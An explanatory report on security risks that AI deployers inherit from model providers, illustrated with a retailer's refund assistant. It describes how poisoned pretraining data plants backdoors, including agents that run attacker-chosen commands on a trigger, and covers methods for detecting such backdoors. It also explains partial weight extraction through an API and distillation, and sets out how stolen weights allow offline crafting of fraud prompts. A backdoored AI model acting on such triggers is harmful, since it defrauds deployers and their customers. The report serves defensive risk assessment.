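# Security risks that AI deployers inherit from model providers, and how to document them

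## Providers, deployers and the risks that pass between them

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build the model themselves. Training a large language model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a small number of companies train models and a much larger number rent access to one or download a copy. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or products, usually with someone else's model. A *provider* trains the model, or hosts it and sells access. Along with the model, the deployer takes on some of the provider's security problems. If an attacker tampers with the training data or breaks into the provider's servers, the deployer cannot stop it and may never hear of it, but the deployer's customers can be harmed.

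### One refund and the parties behind it

An online retailer might use a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. The assistant runs on a hosted model, which the retailer reaches over a network without ever holding its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the assistant's software sends the model the message and a list of tools it may call, including one that pays refunds. The model replies with structured text that names the refund tool and an amount, and the software reads that text and makes the payment. As Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the model only produces text, and the surrounding software carries out the action. The retailer can therefore put a check between the model's output and the payment.

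Several parties contributed to that refund. Data suppliers provided the text used to train the model. Some sell datasets under contract, and many are people who publish web pages that a crawler collects. They can influence what the model learns, but they see nothing of the retailer. The model developer chose the training data, trained the model and decides when to release a new version. Unlike the retailer, it can examine the training data and the weights.

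The hosting service runs the model on its own machines, which handle customers' messages and the model's answers, and it controls the settings under which the model runs. Developer and host are sometimes the same company. When they are not, what the developer can see depends on the host's arrangements. AWS says in its documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers, that it copies each developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. On another page, AWS describes a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allows Bedrock to keep customers' data and share it with the developers. A retailer using one of those models could easily read only the first page and wrongly record that the developer cannot see its customers' data.

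The next party is the application builder, a software firm that the retailer hired. It writes the assistant's standing instructions and connects the assistant to the order database and the refund tool. It can change these, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model. The retailer, as the deployer, sets the refund policy and decides how much the assistant may pay out without a human's approval. It also sees the ledger, so it is probably the only party that could notice money going to the wrong people.

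*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted-model security. It describes an exchange in which the customer hands over data and receives the provider's claims about which model ran and how much text it processed.

### Threats, controls and what remains

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a *threat* as a potential harmful event that a weakness in the system makes possible. A *control* is a safeguard against a threat, whether software, a procedure or a person who checks. *Evidence* is whatever lets someone conclude that the control exists and works, such as a test result, a log or an auditor's report. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place. Organisations record all this in a *risk register*, which lists each risk with its owner, controls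 and residual risk.

A risk register entry that names a control looks complete even without evidence that the control works. NIST, the US standards agency, advises in its December 2025 guidance on risk registers that a competent assessor should evaluate the controls. In an example with outside suppliers, it notes that the assessment will probably involve several parties.

There are four usual ways to treat a risk. The retailer could *avoid* it by giving the assistant no refund tool. It could *reduce* the risk, which NIST calls mitigating, by capping refunds. It could *transfer* part of the cost to an insurer, or to the provider through a contract. Or it could *accept* the risk, with a named person responsible for the decision and a plan to keep monitoring the risk. Doing nothing also counts as acceptance. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2022) rules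 out "ignore risk" as a choice, and says many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them had accepted serious risks.

NIST calculates exposure as the loss from an event multiplied by its probability. In one of its examples, a $2,000 computer in an often unattended reception area has a 75% chance of being stolen, so the exposure is $1,500. The owner accepts this because the computer holds nothing confidential. This calculation is much harder for a tampered model, because the retailer has no good way to estimate the probability.

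The loss is easier to manage. Suppose the assistant's software rejects any refund above $100 and stops paying refunds after $5,000 in a day. Wrongful refunds then cannot exceed $5,000 a day, whether the cause is a tampered model or a persuasive customer. This is a *compensating control*, a measure that limits the harm of a failure the deployer cannot prevent. It works only if the software enforces the limits, since an instruction telling the model to stay under $100 relies on the model, which may have failed. It also doesn't prevent a compromised assistant from causing other harm, such as leaking order histories or making false promises.

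### Who can prevent, who can limit, who can verify

Many risk documents have a single column for who is responsible. For the refund assistant, that column would have to hold the answers to three separate questions: who can prevent the cause, who can limit the harm, and who can verify that the control works.

For an excessive refund limit, the retailer can handle prevention, damage limitation and verification itself. For *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with training data to make the model learn behaviour the attacker wants, these tasks fall to different parties. The developer and its data suppliers can prevent it, and the retailer can limit the damage with its refund cap. Verification falls mostly to the developer, or to an outside assessor given access by the developer, because the retailer has no access to the training data.

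The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, says that each component should have exactly one accountable party, so that suppliers cannot blame one another during an incident. But a single incident can involve several components and therefore several accountable parties. In CoSAI's example, an attacker uses *prompt injection*, text that a model mistakes for instructions, to make a chatbot reveal personal data. CoSAI holds the model developer accountable for the model's susceptibility, the application builder for the missing input checks and data access controls, and the deploying organisation for having defined which data the chatbot could reach. In the retailer's register, the same attack on the refund assistant needs at least two entries, one for the model's weakness and one for the assistant's permissions, because the retailer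 can fix only the permissions.

The owner column can also mislead because the owner it names may be unable to do anything about the cause of the risk. NIST observes that a cloud company may own a system while a business unit of its customer owns the risk and bears the loss.

These distinctions give two basic categories of risk. A *provider-inherited risk* is one that can harm the deployer but whose cause only the provider can prevent, such as poisoned training data or theft of the model's weights. A *deployer-controlled risk* is one whose cause the deployer can prevent or reduce itself.

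The harm falls on the deployer largely because customers deal with the deployer. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, gave a passenger information that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary on such cases, the tribunal found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. CoSAI puts the bill at $812.02. The case did not involve a poisoned model, so it leaves open how a tribunal would treat one. The commentary defends liability for deployers partly because businesses control the training data, "directly or by inherent risk", but a retailer using a hosted model has little direct control over that data.

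Deployers also tend to know less about inherited risks than the people who could prevent them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks inside each company in the supply chain. Some risks arise only when different companies' components are combined, so no single supplier would have seen them beforehand. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes a case involving recruitment software. The provider's risk assessment focused on model properties such as accuracy and fairness, and paid less attention to how the model would feed into hiring decisions. When the researchers traced the flow of information, they found responsibilities without a clear owner and residual risks missing from the analysis. This is only one case, but the problem would probably recur elsewhere.

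The deployer also cannot make up the difference with its own tools. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences, of which customers or application builders could deploy 20 without the provider's help. The other 30, including every cryptographic and hardware mechanism, needed the provider. The count describes a sample of research papers, so it does not measure how much protection each side controls.

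### False coverage

*False coverage* occurs when a risk document shows a threat as handled, but there is no recorded control that addresses it or no evidence for such a control. This can happen without anyone lying, because the entry is usually based on a true statement about a different issue.

The retailer's register, for example, lists data poisoning with "SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001" in the controls column. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. CoSAI assigns such certifications to the platform provider, which runs the infrastructure, and training-data governance to the model developer, which may be a different company. Even if one company does both, an audit of who can log in to the servers doesn't check whether the training data contained planted documents, unless its scope explicitly covers that. The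 certifications belong in the register as evidence for the controls the auditors examined, but the poisoning entry still has no evidence of a control.

Other threats go unrecorded because they are marked "not applicable". CoSAI's responsibility matrix, a table that assigns each layer of an AI system to provider or customer, puts "N/A" in the customer's cell for the model layer when the customer buys a finished AI product. This is a reasonable division of labour, since the customer has no work to do there. But if the retailer copies the "N/A" into its risk register, readers will take it to mean that the model poses no risk to the retailer. CoSAI lists limited visibility into training data among the risks of finished products, so the retailer should keep the entry and mark it as inherited.

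The third example is a contract clause that someone has counted as a technical control. Suppose the provider promises "appropriate safeguards" for its models and agrees to compensate the retailer for certain losses. The promise may give the provider a reason to behave well, and the compensation is useful, but neither detects a tampered model or stops a refund. The compensation belongs in the register as a risk transfer, which NIST describes as sharing only a portion of the consequences. The retailer still bears the loss of customers' trust. The clause is more useful if it requires the provider to share test results or report incidents, because the retailer then has a way to get evidence, although it has only a promise until that evidence arrives.

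### How the boundary moves

How a deployer obtains a model determines which risks it inherits and which it controls. In a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the provider runs everything from the model to the user interface. With a hosted model, the deployer or its builder writes the application. With an *open-weight model*, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, the deployer can run the whole system in-house. The table shows who can prevent each cause, counting the application builder with the deployer.

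| Cause | Finished product | Hosted model | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Break-in at the servers that run the model | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| Unannounced change to the model | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| Faulty link between model and refund tool | Mostly provider | Deployer | Deployer |
| Refund limit set too high | Deployer, if the product has the setting | Deployer | Deployer |

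Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products, because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. That is probably good advice for a company without security staff. However, a finished product reduces only the deployer's duties, not the risks from training, and it may leave the deployer with fewer compensating controls. The retailer with its own application can enforce a hard cap on refunds before the refund tool runs, but the buyer of a finished product can only use the settings the provider exposes.

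Some deployers reach a hosted model through a reseller or gateway. The reseller claims to pass requests to a particular model, but Zhou and colleagues note that the customer cannot verify this without additional mechanisms.

Running an open-weight model in-house changes the most. Customers' messages stay on machines that the retailer controls. The model stays the same until the retailer replaces it, whereas a host can change a model's behaviour at any time and, as Rescorla warns, even for particular users. But the retailer must now secure the servers, control access, and filter inputs and outputs, which a host would normally do. The downloaded model may also be malicious. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public library of models. And because the weights are public, attackers can study an exact copy of the retailer's model for as long as they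 like.

The retailer still inherits the training risks when it downloads the weights. It can now test the model as much as it likes, but a model could behave normally in every test and still behave maliciously in use. Rescorla considers it impractical for a customer to inspect the weights, a vast collection of numbers, for malicious design. A developer that publishes the weights need not publish the training data or procedure, so the retailer may know no more about the model's origins than a customer who rents it. When a customer runs its own infrastructure, CoSAI labels the customer's share of the model layer "customer-owned", which it defines as full accountability. The retailer can accept that accountability for data poisoned before the model's release, but it cannot prevent the poisoning. The poisoning entry in its register remains provider-inherited, and the refund cap remains a compensating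 control.

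## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In *post-training*, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Because anyone can publish a web page, an attacker may be able to tamper with pretraining data without breaking into the developer's systems. Attackers usually aim to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase.

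In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of tampering with 0.01% of one image collection at about $60. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and found that safety training failed to remove them (cited in Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It remained unclear how much poisoned text an attacker would need as models and their training data grew.

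### What the researchers did and found

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to that date. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the largest model, this came to about 260 billion tokens.

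The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An attacker could use this behavior to make a service useless on chosen topics, but the researchers picked it mainly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean data weakened the attack. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

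The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

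In a second set of experiments, the researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

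Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through. Some later papers cite the study as if it had shown that the backdoors survive, so anyone who uses the 250-document figure in a risk document should take it from the original paper.

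### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents of the study's average length to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest. Larger models would then be safer, because few attackers could plant that much text. If 250 documents are enough for both, a larger model has no such protection, and its larger training set gives the attacker more places to hide them.

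A deployer cannot list the provider's training on trillions of tokens as a control against poisoning in the risk register, because diluting the poisoned documents with clean data did not protect any of the models in the experiment.

However, 250 documents were enough for one simple behaviour, and a different behaviour might need far more, so 250 is not a general threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and during training, so the number of documents needed may be "near-constant" only under certain conditions.

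The attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which developers filter heavily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for text planted in the comment sections of web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a public web crawl. About 72% of comments survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated tools. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on live sites, and they tested only one publicly documented set of filters, so a commercial developer's filters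 may do better or worse. They also found that text in automated web advertisements would hardly ever get through.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Two studies from 2026 followed poisoned models through post-training, and they point in different directions on model size.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking company name in a file path, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the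 smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

Without the trigger, the malicious command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard ability tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest model), so a developer checking those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

The poison in these main runs was hundreds of times larger than in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried a smaller dose of 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. The rare-string backdoor still worked after post-training, but on only 1.4% of prompts, and they ran this test only once. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but far too few to control an agent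 reliably.

Graf and colleagues studied a vaguer effect, a preference for one brand over its rival, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the two largest kept under 15%. Larger models therefore lost more of the planted behaviour in this study, whereas in the other study they kept more of it. The results may differ because a preference has no trigger and clean examples may correct it more easily, or because the training recipes were different. Neither study tested models close to the size of leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect those to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would take more computing power than they had. For now, deployers have no good reason to treat a model's size or safety training as evidence that it has no backdoor.

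### What a deployer's own tests can show

Suppose the retailer from the previous section tests its refund assistant on 3,000 messages, drawn at random from the kinds its customers write, and the assistant handles them all correctly. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on fewer than about 0.1% of ordinary messages. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

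This is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but it is nearly worthless against a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one of a billion equally likely phrases and each test tries a different one. The chance that 3,000 tests include the trigger is 3 in a million, and the retailer would need 500 million tests for an even chance of finding it. An attacker who knows the phrase can type it into every message, so the assistant could fail on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary messages and still pay out every time the attacker asks.

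Real triggers may be easier to hit than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. If a million of the billion phrases worked, the retailer's 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Realistic tests could also include a trigger that occurs naturally in a company's own data, like the file paths in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Including the retailer's brand names, order formats and file names in the test messages is therefore worthwhile. But the retailer cannot calculate how much this helps, because it doesn't know what the trigger is or how many variants work. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near misses.

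*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways to search for triggers using only prompts, on six models with known backdoors. One method fed the model's answers back to it as new prompts and found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds. The other repeated the same prompt and found one in 0.83%. Both did much better than guessing among a billion phrases, but neither found anything on one of the six models.

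A public contest was a less controlled but more realistic test. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, challenged the public to find backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models and a small practice model. For the large models, contestants could send prompts and read the *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes, which a hosted model's customers normally don't see. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the organisers reported that about 15 people found the backdoor in the small model and three people found the backdoor in one of the large models. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

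The contest also produced false leads. For example, tushard found that opening instructions as harmless as "Hello." repeatedly made one model write insecure password code, but this was not the backdoor Jane Street had planted. Strange behaviour in a test would give the retailer a reason to investigate, but it would not show that someone had poisoned the model.

### Scanning the weights

In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant describes making no progress with prompts and activations for about a month. On the last day, the contestant compared the large models' weights with those of the public model that Jane Street had modified. This exposed one backdoor, which made the model simulate the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle, whenever it received a suitable grid.

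Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no clean original for comparison. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often contains fragments of training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that keep recurring and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It measures whether the model processes the string separately from the question, gives less varied answers and departs from what it would normally write. Finally, it checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

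*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead examines how *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller dataset) has changed a model's weights, using clean fine-tuned models as a reference. The table compares the results.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random phrases (worked example) | Prompts | 3-in-a-million chance | Not applicable |
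| *Output-to-Input Loops*, answers fed back | Prompts | Trigger hit in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |
| *Output-to-Input Loops*, same prompt repeated | Prompts | Trigger hit in 0.83% of rounds | 0 in 1,200 rounds |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed-output backdoors | Model files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure-code backdoors | Model files | 5 of 6 models | No separate figure |
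| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible* | Weights before and after fine-tuning | All models in the study | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |

The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or about one in eight, so a clean scan should cut the odds of such a backdoor to roughly an eighth of what they were. The 3,000 clean prompts in the worked example barely change the odds.

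The false-alarm figures are uncertain. One study found no false alarms in 13 clean models, but the true rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The two false alarms in the other study came from clean models trained with a different setting from the rest, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they tested for it. A retailer scanning a model trained in an unfamiliar way could have the same problem.

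The detection rates also apply only to particular kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters with backdoors added by fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to poison from pretraining. Their scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a backdoor that responds to meaning, in this case an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning. Even though they already knew the hidden behaviour, they succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

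Detecting a backdoor when it is triggered may be easier than finding the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple detectors that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. The detectors separated bad cases from normal ones almost perfectly, but this was in models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose.

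Customers of hosted models cannot use any of these methods. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner does not work on models available only over a network. If the retailer downloads an open-weight model, it can run the scan itself and keep the result as evidence. With a hosted model, it can ask whether the provider ran a scan, but it cannot check even a signed answer by repeating the scan.

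### Evidence from outside the laboratory

A security manager might object that all this is research, and that real attackers mostly go after ordinary software. The objection has some merit, since the backdoors in the experiments above were all planted as tests. Microsoft also distinguishes poisoned weights from malware hidden in a model's files, which runs as soon as someone loads the model. The 91 "malicious models" on Hugging Face mentioned in the previous section are therefore not 91 known cases of poisoned weights. Malware scanners and normal software security can deal with malware in model files, and a retailer with a small budget should probably start there.

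The lack of a well-documented case is weak evidence about how often poisoning happens. A good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it, and customers of hosted models cannot scan for one. Even when a backdoor is used, the damage might look like an ordinary model error or the work of a fraudulent customer. An accurate register entry would list the probability as unknown. If it states that there are no known incidents, it should also record who searched, where and when. Listing "no known incidents" as a control would wrongly suggest that something is in place to reduce the risk.

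Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because a backdoored agent must act to do damage, whatever the trigger. They suggest restricting the agent's permissions, allowing only approved actions and asking a human to confirm risky ones. The retailer's refund cap is one such control.

### Poisoning of the deployer's own data

In the cases so far, the poison entered before the retailer received the model. The retailer can also introduce poison through data that it collects or stores itself. That risk is deployer-controlled, so it needs its own entry in the register.

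Poisoned data can enter through fine-tuning, for example if the retailer trains a model further on its old customer-service conversations, many of which contain text written by customers. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Adding more clean conversations would therefore not protect the retailer much. However, the retailer can decide whose conversations to include, record where they came from, restrict who may edit them and compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. These steps do not remove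 a backdoor that was already in the model, and experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning may not remove it either.

The second target is the document store, where many assistants look up relevant documents, such as a returns policy, to add to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who can edit those documents can change the answers without changing the model's weights. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, one attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends protecting the store with the same controls as training data, because it influences the model's behaviour in the same way. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) treats building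 a model and integrating it into an application as separate stages with their own risks. It places document lookup in the second stage, which the deployer or its application builder usually runs.

The remedies also differ. If the retailer finds a poisoned returns policy, it can delete the document, and the assistant will stop using it once any stored copies are gone. If its fine-tuning data was poisoned, it can fine-tune the original model again on cleaned data. With an inherited backdoor, it has to wait for a fix from the provider or switch to another model, and its tests may not show whether the replacement is clean.

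## Theft of model weights and unauthorised access at the provider

Unlike poisoning, which changes a model before the deployer receives it, theft gives someone else a copy of the model, or the use of it, and leaves the original unchanged. If an attacker copied the weights behind the retailer's refund assistant, the assistant would answer as before and the retailer's logs would look normal. The retailer would probably learn of the theft only if the provider noticed it and disclosed it.

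### Copying, extracting, imitating and using without permission

People use "model theft" for at least four different events, and a control against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The most serious form of unauthorised access at a provider is copying the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent per thousand tokens, and the provider cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites the 2023 leak of a Meta language model and a leak that the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024. Hosting companies also hold weights,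 so a thief could target them instead of the developer. Attackers breached one such host, Fireworks AI, in October 2026.

An attacker can also recover part of a model through its public interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes doing this to OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. Just before it produces a token, a model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a fixed matrix *W*, the *projection layer*, to get a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary: *s* = *Wh*. In these models, *V* is in the tens of thousands and *d* is much smaller. Each list of scores is a combination of the same *d* columns of *W*, whatever the prompt. The researchers collected more than *d* lists and counted how many were independent, meaning that no combination of the others could produce them. This count stopped at *d*, which was 1,024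 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The lists also revealed *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore push tokens into the top few, a few at a time, and work out their scores. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, and OpenAI restricted using those two features together. The attack recovered one layer from each of two small models, which is not enough to run either model. But it confirmed that the interface, which only the provider controls, determines how much an outsider can learn. Zhou and colleagues make the same point.

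In *distillation*, the attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a successful attack. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and the imitation must do better on tests of high-risk abilities such as coding and hacking after training on them. The imitation has its own weights and may respond differently from the original, so it is a poorer guide to the weaknesses of the retailer's assistant.

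Finally, someone may use a model without permission, typically with a stolen *API key*, the password that software sends with each request. The attacker doesn't get the weights, and loses access when the provider cancels the key. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's systems, staff and customers, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Theft of the retailer's own key is a deployer-controlled risk, because the retailer can store its keys safely and replace them regularly, while theft of a key from one of the provider's contractors is provider-inherited.

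### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 companies because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

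According to a Bloomberg report, extracted at length on Slashdot, one member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models through a company for which this person had evaluated them under contract. The group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said that format had been revealed by a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several leading developers train their models. The group asked Mythos for things like simple websites and avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic would not notice.

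Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* concludes that Anthropic was breached because of Mercor, and Mercor because of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to many AI models. A group called TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, and another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor and allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data. The article overstates Mercor's role in the Anthropic breach. The Mercor data helped the unauthorized users find the address, but they got in with the contractor's permission, and an insider might have found the address some other way.

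In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went further (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Its August 2026 Risk Report was more definite. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report describes contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that the contractors had not taken any weights, accessed customer data or breached its core networks.

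The month, the model and the contractor route all match Bloomberg's story, so both accounts probably describe the same incident. They differ on how the users got in, and the Mercor link still depends on Bloomberg's unnamed source. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's finding about the weights, but it is consistent with the method of access, because an API key normally lets its holder send prompts but not download the model's files. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes unauthorised access, but someone who read only the title could record it as a leak of the weights. The article also quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who argued that if a random online group had got in, China had too. His only evidence was the ease of the first intrusion.

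A retailer using Anthropic's models would have suffered no direct harm, but it should still record the incident as unfavourable evidence about the provider's control over contractors. On the same contractor platforms, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not covered these platforms, and the company later raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The retailer could therefore ask whether a provider's audits and risk assessments cover its contractors' systems.

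### How a theft could harm a deployer

Most of the routes from stolen weights to a deployer's losses are inference, though there is evidence for some of the steps.

An attacker who has a copy of the weights can prepare an attack offline. Suppose a fraudster wants a message that makes the refund assistant pay for an undamaged parcel. Every attempt on the live assistant leaves a log entry and may get the account closed. A million attempts of 500 tokens each on a stolen copy would cost about $2,500 at RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, and neither the retailer nor the provider would see them. The fraudster could also use the weights to calculate which changes to the wording bring the model closer to the desired answer. Researchers already do this with open-weight models, but its use against a deployer after a theft is an inference. The stolen copy lacks the retailer's standing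 instructions and software checks, so some messages that work offline would fail on the live assistant. The retailer's refund cap would also limit the loss.

A thief who runs a copy of the model on their own computers also escapes the provider's monitoring and bans, because a provider can only monitor and block what passes through its systems. In a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that it disrupted the activity in every case, but it could not have cut off someone running a stolen copy. The resulting harm may have little to do with which companies use the model. A criminal with a stolen model could write fraudulent emails to the retailer's staff even if the retailer had chosen a different provider, so the retailer should count this harm under its general entries for fraud and hacking.

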